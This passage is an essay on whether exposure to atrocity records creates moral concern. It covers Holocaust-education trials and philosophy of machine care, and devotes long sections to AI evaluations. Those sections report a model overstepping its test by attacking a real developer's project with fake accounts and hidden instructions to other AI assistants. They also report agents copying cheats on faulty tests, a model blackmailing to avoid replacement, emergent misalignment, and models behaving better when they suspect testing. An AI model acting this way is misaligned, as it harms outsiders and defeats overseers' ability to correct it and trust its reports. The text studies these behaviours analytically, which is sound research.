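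The study only partly supports the first half of its title, that psychopaths know right from wrong. With groups of 14 and 35, a simple comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 of a standard deviation, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in the psychopaths' answers. The researchers did not measure whether the psychopaths cared, but inferred that they didn't from what psychopaths are known to be like. The 23 other offenders also gave normal answers, so people who aren't psychopaths can also pass a test of moral judgment and still behave badly.

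People with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are a cleaner comparison because many of them learned morality before the injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that these patients refute internalism. They reason about morals at a normal level, but they often don't act accordingly, and their skin doesn't show the usual electrical response to emotionally charged material. Her critics reply that the patients may have lost their moral concepts, may be using moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or may still have some motivation. Skin conductance measures arousal, so a missing response doesn't show that a patient has no motive.

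These studies can't settle whether internalism is true. Internalism requires only that people who sincerely judge an act wrong have some motivation to avoid it, and violent people could have that motivation but usually act on stronger ones. But the studies show that people who behave callously can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of etiquette about as well as others can. Testing only this ability is therefore a poor way to identify dangerous people. Blair's small study suggests that the reasons people volunteer for their verdicts might be more informative, at least until they learn that they are being assessed on whether they mention the victim's welfare.

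### Whether learning about atrocity makes people care more

Many schools teach the Holocaust in the hope that students will become more tolerant and readier to help others. In *Learning about and from the Holocaust?*, Witherow-Culpepper and Williams (2025) reviewed the evidence from Britain and the United States and found little support for this effect. Few of the studies had a control group. In one large survey of English secondary schools, 68% of students did not know what antisemitism meant, and some mentioned Jewish wealth and power when asked why the Nazis had persecuted the Jews. The review also describes an "empathy ceiling", where students who see too many horrifying images may take in less and feel less.

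Randomised trials give better evidence, because chance decides who gets the lesson. In *Never Again*, Bowen and Kisida (2019) studied 865 students from 15 schools who visited the Holocaust museum in Houston. The students took the main survey about a week before or after the visit, depending on whether they were born on an odd or even date. At the museum they heard survivors' testimony on film and entered a railcar of the type used for deportations. The guides stressed that people at the time could choose to be perpetrators, bystanders, rescuers or "upstanders" (people who step in to help).

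After the visit students knew more, answering 64% of the factual questions correctly instead of 57%. Their support for protecting civil liberties over keeping order rose by 0.17 of a standard deviation. Religious tolerance fell from 2.41 to 2.33 on a scale from 0 to 3. The standard deviation on that scale was 0.43, so the change was

(2.33 − 2.41) / 0.43 ≈ −0.19

or −0.18 after adjustment for the students' backgrounds. The visit did not turn anyone into a bigot. Both groups overwhelmingly gave tolerant answers, and the difference was largely between agreeing and strongly agreeing. Empathy and willingness to step in did not change significantly.

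Bowen and Kisida also paid each student five dollars and invited them to privately donate some of it to one of two human rights charities. Students surveyed before the visit gave $1.97 on average, and those surveyed afterwards gave $1.96. This is the best measure of concern in any of these trials, because giving cost the students money. Students with a college-educated parent became somewhat more likely to give away all five dollars. But Bowen and Kisida report 126 subgroup estimates, and about a dozen of those would look significant at the 10% level by chance.

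The typical student had already taken four or five lessons on the Holocaust before the trip, so the trial measured what a museum visit and another lesson or two added, not the full effect of learning about the Holocaust.

In Arkansas, Matthew Lee and Molly Beck used a lottery to give 50 of 105 students places at a one-day conference where a Holocaust survivor spoke. In their 2019 working paper, the first results were encouraging for both knowledge and willingness to step in on behalf of others. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of Holocaust Education on Adolescents' Civic Values* (Lee and Beck, 2021), added a second year and a third school, and only the result for willingness to step in remained encouraging. Students reported that willingness themselves on a survey, shortly after a day of talks about people who had failed to step in.

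The newest trial comes from the ADL, which announced it in August 2026 under the headline *A Single Classroom Lesson Significantly Reduces Antisemitic Attitudes Among Teens*. The trial included 372 students in nine schools. The 45-minute lesson presented antisemitism as a recurring conspiracy theory. In the full report, *Classroom Lesson Lowers Teens' Belief in Antisemitic Tropes*, 9% of the students who had the lesson agreed that Jews have too much power in the United States, compared with 23% of those who had not.

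The ADL was testing a lesson from Echoes & Reflections, a programme it runs in partnership with the USC Shoah Foundation and Yad Vashem (Echoes & Reflections, 2024). The ADL calls the classroom study randomised, but each teacher chose which class would get the lesson, so some of the difference may have come from teachers choosing their more receptive class. The students answered the final questions straight after the lesson, so the effect may not have lasted. A follow-up online experiment randomly assigned 5,005 students to read one of ten short paragraphs or none. Among those who read about antisemitism as a recurring conspiracy theory, 39% agreed that Jews are more loyal to Israel than to America, compared with 51% of those who read nothing. That paragraph was the most effective of the ten, and picking the best of ten tends to exaggerate an effect.

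The three trials measured feelings and readiness to act in different ways:

| Trial | Feeling for others | Readiness to act |
|---|---|---|
| Houston museum visit | Empathy 0.07 standard deviations lower, not significant | Donations of $1.96 against $1.97 |
| Arkansas conference (2019 results) | Empathy 0.21 standard deviations higher, not significant | Stated willingness to step in 0.27 standard deviations higher, significant only at the 10% level |
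| ADL classroom lesson | Warmth towards Jews 9.4 points higher out of 100, not significant | Agreed with 4.1 of 5 statements about helping, against 3.7 |

A larger trial shows much the same pattern. Abt Global's *Can Historical Lessons Improve Civic Engagement?* describes the design, which randomised the training of teachers in Facing History and Ourselves, a programme that uses the Holocaust to teach about civic choices, and surveyed more than 1,200 students. According to Bowen and Kisida's summary of the results, students became more tolerant of people with different views and more confident as citizens, but there was no sign of a change in their civic participation or their social and ethical awareness.

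*In the shoes of the other* (2024) found that high-school students who travelled to Auschwitz became better at taking other people's perspectives and identified more with Jews, compared with a control group. If the students chose whether to go, those who went may have been more open to change. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes another evaluation, of lessons on Jewish identity and history, during the 2026–27 school year.

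### What to expect of other learners

The students in these trials already cared about other people to some extent. In Houston, those who had not yet visited the museum scored 2.32 out of 3 for empathy and gave away almost 40% of their money. A few hours in a museum could hardly add much to what they had learned over many years from families, friends and their own injuries. The trials therefore don't show how the atrocity record would affect a learner that started with no concern for others. But it would be unwise to assume that the record would supply that concern, since it added so little measurable concern even in people who had learned from these other sources.

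A more reasonable hope is that the record can extend a concern the learner already has. Batson's students helped Elaine when they thought she was like them, and Huck needed weeks on a raft to see Jim that way. Testimony might help readers see people they will never meet as like themselves. Lillehammer allows that someone with a mercenary attitude to human life could come to care directly about other people's suffering after experiencing the horrors of war. That would change what the person wants as well as what they believe. But reading about a war is a much weaker experience than living through one.

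A learner should pick up correct moral verdicts more easily than moral concern. The ADL's students changed their answers about Jewish power within 45 minutes, but their warmth towards Jews did not reliably change. A learner that has taken in millions of verdicts should therefore be able to give the right one whether or not it cares, so testers can't find out if it cares by asking for another verdict. Displays of feeling are not much better evidence, because Trapp wept and gave the order anyway, while Kossak-Szczucka organised help for people she said she disliked.

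Bowen and Kisida's five-dollar test comes closer to a real one, because the students could have kept the money without anyone in the classroom knowing. A language model has no money to give up, so a tester would have to find something else for it to lose, such as the completion of a task it has instructions to finish. The tester would also have to mention the person who would be harmed somewhere in the files without drawing attention to them.

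## Whether models act on the lessons they can state

An unplanned event in July 2026 came close to such a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from Anthropic, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model attacked a stranger's software project on the real internet. Stopping would have meant failing the task, and the model had the stranger's details in its files.

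If the model had stopped for the stranger's sake, it would have given better evidence of concern than a chatbot does by refusing to write talking points for Holocaust deniers, since the chatbot gives up nothing by refusing and post-training has rewarded it for doing so. Concern should also persist when the model is ordered to continue, when it sees that its teammates have already continued, and when each step is only slightly worse than the last. Most of the men in Battalion 101 gave in to such pressures, with far more at stake than in any experiment on models.

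### The attack on a stranger's project

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI ran its hacking tests with internet access on and some safety filters off to see what models could do. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and opened several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm.

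The model could state the relevant lesson. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes its reasoning from early in the run, when it ruled out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table". Later it wrote that it was dealing with the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code, "so the consequences are genuine", but it carried on with the attack.

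AISI then tested whether better evidence that the maintainer was real would have stopped the model. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, from which the model continues. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

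With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise more often than not. With all 16, it still went on attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned about those three runs, but the other 22 may be more revealing, because one plain instruction stopped the attack when 16 facts about the victim had not. In those 22 runs, the model behaved much like a guard who gives prisoners water only when the regulations require it.

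Only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Models that stopped typically did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer. Someone who realised halfway through that the target was a real person, and cared, would presumably withdraw the code or at least send a warning.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

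Anthropic also replayed the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic also said the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to hacking, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

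### Explaining the victim away

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and AISI catalogued 15 bad arguments of this kind. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. In 17% it used a decent moral principle to justify the attack, arguing that a responsible exercise would never have anyone attack an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one.

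All the bad arguments favoured continuing, whereas honest confusion would also have produced some that favoured stopping. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model accepts a conclusion partly because it is convenient. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, they also asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated.

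Something similar happens to people who harm others in small steps. Some of Stanley Milgram's volunteers ended up saying the man they had shocked was so stupid that he deserved it. Such a belief relieves a person's discomfort. Nobody knows whether a model feels discomfort, and AISI suggests a simpler explanation. Training that rewards finished tasks may favour whatever conclusions allow a model to finish them. This is a guess, because the institute could not inspect the training and a model's written reasoning may leave out what actually caused its behaviour.

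### Copying a teammate's cheat

No other agent was attacking the maintainer, so the incident offers little evidence about peer pressure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a situation closer to peer pressure in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (models working on tasks by themselves). Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent therefore had to submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

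When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a team, an agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated, but when it held a cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. The effect varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

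A teammate's cheat gave an agent both a kind of permission to cheat and a method. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label. When the label said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered. But the method seems to have mattered too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

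Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem where nobody had cheated yet, at 70% against 32% for agents that had not seen one. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The habit spread quickly but did not necessarily last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

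Dissent reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one honest warning in the team chat, and only 2 after two warnings. However, once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Conformity was also Browning's main explanation for the shootings at Józefów, and Milgram's volunteers, too, were much readier to refuse when others refused first. But the comparison has limits. The agents hurt nobody, and the forbidden method was the only one that passed. A policeman who stepped out had to keep living with comrades who thought him weak, whereas an agent has nobody to face afterwards. And because all 84 agents ran on one model, testing them is more like asking one policeman 84 times than asking 84 different policemen.

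### Milgram's experiment with language models

Researchers have also put models into versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a model played the volunteers. Of 100 simulated people, 75 continued to the last shock, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's first experiment. The model was predicting what a person would do, so the result doesn't show whether the model itself would obey.

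*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) gave models a personality before testing them. GPT-4o with no assigned personality withdrew at shock level 29 on average. When the researchers made it as agreeable as possible, it withdrew between levels 5 and 6. Agreeable versions often apologised and expressed concern for the victim. Making GPT-4o more or less conscientious hardly changed when it withdrew.

People behaved differently in a 2015 study by Laurent Bègue and colleagues, whose volunteers had gone through a version of Milgram's experiment staged as a French television game show. The more agreeable and conscientious volunteers tended to give stronger shocks. A model told to be agreeable seems to act out the kindness the word suggests, while an agreeable person in a studio may be more anxious not to upset the host.

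Status and role also affect how models behave. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that lower-status agents in a conversation were more likely to comply with unsafe requests, though one of these requests was for a dirty joke, which is much less serious than an order to shoot someone. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which casting models as guards led them to use dehumanising language, even though nobody had told them to harm anyone.

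Milgram's experiment is so famous that a model may recognise it and reproduce the known result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows how this can happen with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else in the room gives an obviously wrong answer to a simple perceptual question. Models that received the task without its name almost always ignored the group. When the researchers named the experiment, one model, gpt-oss-120B, usually went along with the wrong answer, but two others still did not. Vaid's faulty programming test is better evidence about conduct, partly because it has no well-known result for a model to reproduce.

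### Changing attitudes without changing knowledge

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment, in work that Nature published in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o further on examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and did not know about. The examples contained nothing about history or morals. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to code about a fifth of the time. It recommended that AI enslave humanity, and when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis, although the training had not addressed what it knew about them.

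The effect did not appear when the team used the same kind of flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The effect seems to have depended on what the code implied about the character who would write it. This fits the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects one of the many characters a model can simulate, since further training could then select a different one.

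In December 2025 an overlapping team reported a stranger case, in which they trained a model on harmless personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model linked them to Hitler, answered as him and expressed his views on other subjects. It could do so only because its earlier training had included a great deal about him. Training on the record of atrocity therefore makes this kind of corruption easier, but a model trained without any information about Hitler could not be used to recognise his admirers.

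OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore good behavior in a model that bad examples had corrupted. This is useful for developers, but it suggests that the restored behavior may be about as shallow as the bad behavior it replaced.

A model's attitude can change without any training. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been live for 16 hours, rather than the underlying language model. Among other things, the new instructions encouraged Grok to offend people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. If xAI is right, the same model that could explain what Hitler had done praised him once its instructions changed. People also change their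 views under pressure, but someone who stopped caring about the victims of genocide because of new instructions at work would not seem to have cared much before.

### Training a model to refuse

Anthropic tries to give its Claude models a more stable character, partly through the constitution it published in January 2026, which includes a lesson from history. People who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and this need acted as a check on them. AI could remove that check by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and ordinary employees they relied on. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs require, and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

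The historical record supports the claim behind this advice that large crimes need many helpers. But in many cases a few people refused and others took their places, as happened at Józefów. Copies of one model could do better or worse than that because they share the same disposition to refuse. If it is sound, thousands of copies will refuse together, but if somebody finds instructions that switch it off, there may be none that refuse.

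Developers can test whether giving a model reasons changes its conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Anthropic researchers described tests that tempted a model to pursue its goals by improper means. Training it on examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples to include deliberation about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced a similar improvement. The model itself was never tempted in those conversations, so practice in advising others had carried over to its own conduct.

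This result is more encouraging than those of most school trials of Holocaust education, in which students learned more without becoming measurably readier to act. But it doesn't establish that the reasons caused the improvement. Training on answers that include deliberation may simply teach a model to pause before acting, and almost any sensible content might have the same effect. A fair comparison would train one copy of the model on good reasons and another on equally long reflections about cost or efficiency that reach the same verdicts, then test both in situations unlike any in their training.

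OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models to reason from written principles against acting covertly. In their 2025 report, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model suspecting that it was being tested.

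### Whether newer models have improved

AISI's larger experiment raises the same doubt about the newest models. The institute wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also examined the reasons models gave when they stopped before doing so. Anthropic makes the Opus and Mythos models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

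| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
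| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to make the attack work, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was off limits or would do harm. "Out of scope" and "harmful" are different reasons too, since the first is about the rules of the exercise and only the second is about the victim. AISI counted them together, so its figures can't show how many models stopped for the maintainer's sake. (Opus 4.8's rate may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.)

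Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models did so far more often, and AISI could not tell how much of their restraint came from better values and how much from guessing the purpose of the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on which explains the improvement. In a separate Anthropic assessment, according to eWeek, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. That 30% is still a hundred times the rate at which Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's exercises,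 so a good score in one set of scenarios does not reliably predict how a model will behave in another.

A model's suspicions about a test can make it look worse than it is if it thinks its target is simulated, or better if it thinks somebody is checking its morals. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. GPT-6 Astra is similarly hard to judge because it wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

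This makes the July incident more valuable than most planned experiments. AISI meant to measure hacking skill, so Mythos 5 had no examiner of its conduct to impress, and the maintainer was a real person. AISI also argues that testers should take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says the situation isn't real, because models have said this while attacking real people.

### People who know better

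People also often fail to act on the principles they state. Milgram described his experiment to 110 people, including 39 psychiatrists, and asked each when they would stop giving shocks. All of them said they would stop before the end. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, but only 10% of those in a hurry did. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but they were not significantly more likely to help.

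Mythos 5 may have understood its own answers even though it acted against them, just as most of Milgram's volunteers knew that electric shocks hurt but kept giving what they believed were shocks. This comparison doesn't show that the model was concerned about the maintainer. The seminary students who hurried past may have cared about strangers in general, but the evidence for that would have to come from how they behaved on other days. Matching human conduct would also be a low standard for a system learning from records of atrocity, since so many of the people in them knew they were doing wrong.

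Many of the people who obeyed in Milgram's experiments showed signs of a struggle, such as sweating, trembling, arguing with the experimenter and asking him to check on the man in the next room. Testers could look for comparable signs in a model's actions, ignoring how distressed its reasoning sounds. A model with some concern might still attack under pressure, but it might ask the people running the exercise beforehand whether the maintainer had agreed to take part, choose the least damaging method, or tell the maintainer afterwards what it had done.

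## Whether a machine could care about victims

Even if a model did show such signs of concern for the maintainer, some philosophers would deny that it cared, because they think no machine can care about anyone. Most of them write about moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and to answer for one's actions. Each argues that machines lack something moral agency requires. If caring about victims requires the same thing, their arguments also imply that machines can't care about victims.

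### Whether caring takes experience

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent and concludes that it could not. She regards algorithms as partial zombies, since they do some of the things people do, such as choosing whom to hire, and feel nothing. Applied to concern, her argument goes like this:

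1. Caring about victims requires a grasp of what it means to hurt someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pain or pleasure can grasp this.
3. Machines feel nothing.
4. So no machine cares about victims.

The second premise requires only some experience of pain. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour because they have felt other pain. She thinks the "values" of a machine that has never felt pain could only be items on a list, each with a numerical weight.

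Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary seems to support her. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour from black-and-white books and screens. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. A language model that had read every testimony from the camps and felt nothing would be in the same position with pain as Mary was with colour before she left the room.

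Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains. David Lewis thought she gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red, and Jackson later gave up his own conclusion. Even if she learns a new fact, she could have warned a driver that the light was red without it, as long as she had an instrument to detect the color. Véliz's argument depends on whether concern needs what Mary lacked.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral understanding does not require consciousness. A machine that has never felt pain could still know what causes pain, how it changes people's behavior, and that people want it to stop. People can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they cannot imagine what the octopus feels. The weakness of such examples is that the people in them have all felt something themselves. Semler accepts this, and admits that no existing being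 has moral understanding without consciousness.

Some people come fairly close to being Mary. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied twelve patients born unable to feel bodily pain. They rated injuries described in words as about as painful as other people did, and were about as good at seeing pain in faces. But when they watched films of injuries that did not show how the victim reacted, they gave lower and more variable ratings. Patients with more emotional empathy made higher estimates. So people can recognise pain they have never felt, but they are more likely to underestimate it when nobody is screaming. That would be a serious weakness in a reader of deportation timetables. (It doesn't refute Véliz, since the patients had presumably known fear and grief.)

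Véliz also argues, following Hume, that beliefs alone move nobody to act morally, so something that feels nothing has no motive to do so. She writes that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. Claude Mythos 5 rather fits this description, since 16 facts about its victim did not stop its attack but a plain instruction usually did.

Semler replies that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and need not feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may have no feeling about the marker. A machine could want people to be well off in the same sense. Semler adds that if moral motives were always feelings, people would help others only to feel better, which few philosophers believe.

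That last step is not yet justified. The students in Batson's experiment who felt for Elaine offered to take her shocks even when they could have left. They seem to have acted because of that feeling, but not in order to relieve it. Véliz can say that feelings motivate caring people in this way, but she has not shown that nothing else could.

### Whether machines can act for reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments in 2015 against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The first, set out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment because someone would have to write that judgment down as rules, which nobody can do. As McDowell and Dancy argued, any set of rules will sometimes give an answer that strikes a sensible person as wrong.

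An objection on the blog at the time was that a machine could instead infer its own principles from many cases. Language models have since learned a great deal in roughly this way, so the original argument is now much less convincing.

The second argument applies however the machine works out its answers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He obeys the laws of war, but most people would still be uneasy about sending him. They would also be uneasy about a soldier who did everything correctly but was unmoved by killing. The three philosophers suggest this is because people who kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons. A machine cannot, because acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the attitude that something counts in favour of the act. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later argued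 in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that machines cannot understand the value of a human life.

One reply is that a machine might make fewer mistakes. In an example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a soldier with sound moral judgment picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, choosing the soldier would mean 150 more wrong targets. Purves and colleagues accept that a difference like this could outweigh their objection. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, so a machine that cannot act for bad reasons may be preferable to soldiers who will probably act for good ones.

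The massacre at Józefów complicates this reply. A machine that could neither hate Jews nor fear looking weak would have lacked the motives that Goldhagen and Browning attributed to the killers, but it would also have lacked the motives of the dozen or so men who opted out of the killing.

These replies concern whether armies should use such machines. Whether a machine could care depends on the claim that it cannot have reasons, which can be tested. Semler holds that an agent responds to reasons only if it would have acted differently had the reasons been different. Mythos 5 failed this test with the maintainer, because more facts about the maintainer did not stop it. But another model could pass, and Purves and colleagues would then have to explain why passing repeatedly, in unfamiliar situations, still wouldn't count as having reasons.

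### Whether caring takes a life of one's own

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, starts with the case of Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its suggestion and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks most readers will find Adam shallow, though nobody would think so of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage. Anyone competent could do the mortgage calculation, but the decision about the father is Adam's, and Adam, not the app, will feel remorse if he comes to regret it.

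Drawing on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that moral problems belong to particular people. A decision could be a machine's own only if it made sense to say that guilt could blight the machine's life or that forgiveness could transform it. The machine would also need a face and body expressive enough for others to tell real remorse from fake. Sparrow struggles to imagine such a machine, and suspects that if one existed, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

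He also thinks that a speaker's life gives weight to moral advice, so the same sentence can be profound when a good person says it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. This may explain some of the irritation with chatbots that end every answer about genocide with a call to remember, when people would listen to a survivor who used the same words.

However, having moral authority is different from caring. A six-year-old can care a great deal about her sick brother and have nothing wise to say about his treatment. Sparrow's point about remorse is more relevant, because we expect people to feel remorse when they hurt someone they care about. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots in a war will sometimes make mistakes, so they need to respond properly when people blame them. A robot could do that by correcting its errors, without suffering. But the policeman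 who came back uninvited in 1964 to tell investigators what he had done at Józefów could not correct it, because his victims had been dead for 22 years. If remorse includes being pained by what one has done, a machine that only updated its behaviour would not have it.

Sparrow's demand for a face is harder to defend. Some people are born with paralysed faces, and we don't conclude that they feel no remorse. Readers also take the concern in a ghetto diary seriously without having seen its author. Sparrow could fairly answer that they know the author had a human life, but then their reason for taking the concern seriously is the author's life rather than a face.

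Véliz and Sparrow share the practical worry that blaming machines will excuse their makers. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics who have considered the matter hold a human responsible for whatever a machine does. That would be a sensible rule even if some machines did care, just as a hospital remains responsible for its wards however devoted its nurses are.

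### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of what machines feel. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. They then choose something observable about its actions and set a threshold. If h(a) is the harm done by action a, and t is the most harm allowed, then

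the agent is good if h(a) ≤ t for every action a, and evil if h(a) > t for any of them.

Nothing in this requires a mind, free will or responsibility. It also applies to animals and organisations.

By Floridi and Sanders's standard, Mythos 5 is evil if the threshold is trying to slip malicious code to an outsider. GPT-5.5 counts as good in AISI's exercises, although it stopped mostly because of practical obstacles. Sorting systems by conduct may be right for someone deciding which one to switch off, but it gives a system that lacked only the opportunity to do harm the same grade as one that cared. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already means that people can praise or blame it. If she is right, Floridi and Sanders have described something useful but are wrong to call it moral agency.

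A bolder view is that concern is a functional role, meaning that a state counts as concern because of what it does. Such a state directs attention to whatever harms somebody, counts against plans that would harm them even when there is no other reason to reject those plans, and leads to attempts to find another way to help when the usual one is blocked. On this view, a machine with such a state would care, whatever it was made of, just as an artificial heart is a heart because it pumps blood.

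Critics find this too cheap. A smoke alarm detects danger to people and responds, and nobody thinks it cares about them. But the alarm does hardly any of what concern does. It can't find another way to wake a deaf tenant, and it has no other aims to give up for her. A more serious difficulty is that concern has to be for the victim's sake. A model might protect people only because protecting them earned high ratings in training. Testers could see whether it went on protecting them when its instructions promised higher ratings for neglect, much as a good nurse would go on feeding her patients if someone offered her money to stop. (Retraining the model would be an unfair version of the test. Years of propaganda can change people too, and they may still have cared beforehand.)

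In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh took a third position, that a robot that learned to appear moved and moral might be able to take part in moral life in much the same way people do. He thought that robots that followed rules without any emotion would resemble psychopaths and could be dangerous. He also saw no sign that robots had the consciousness or feelings that emotions seem to require, or any clear way to find out if they ever did. But he argued that people can't directly observe each other's feelings either, and trust one another based on how they appear.

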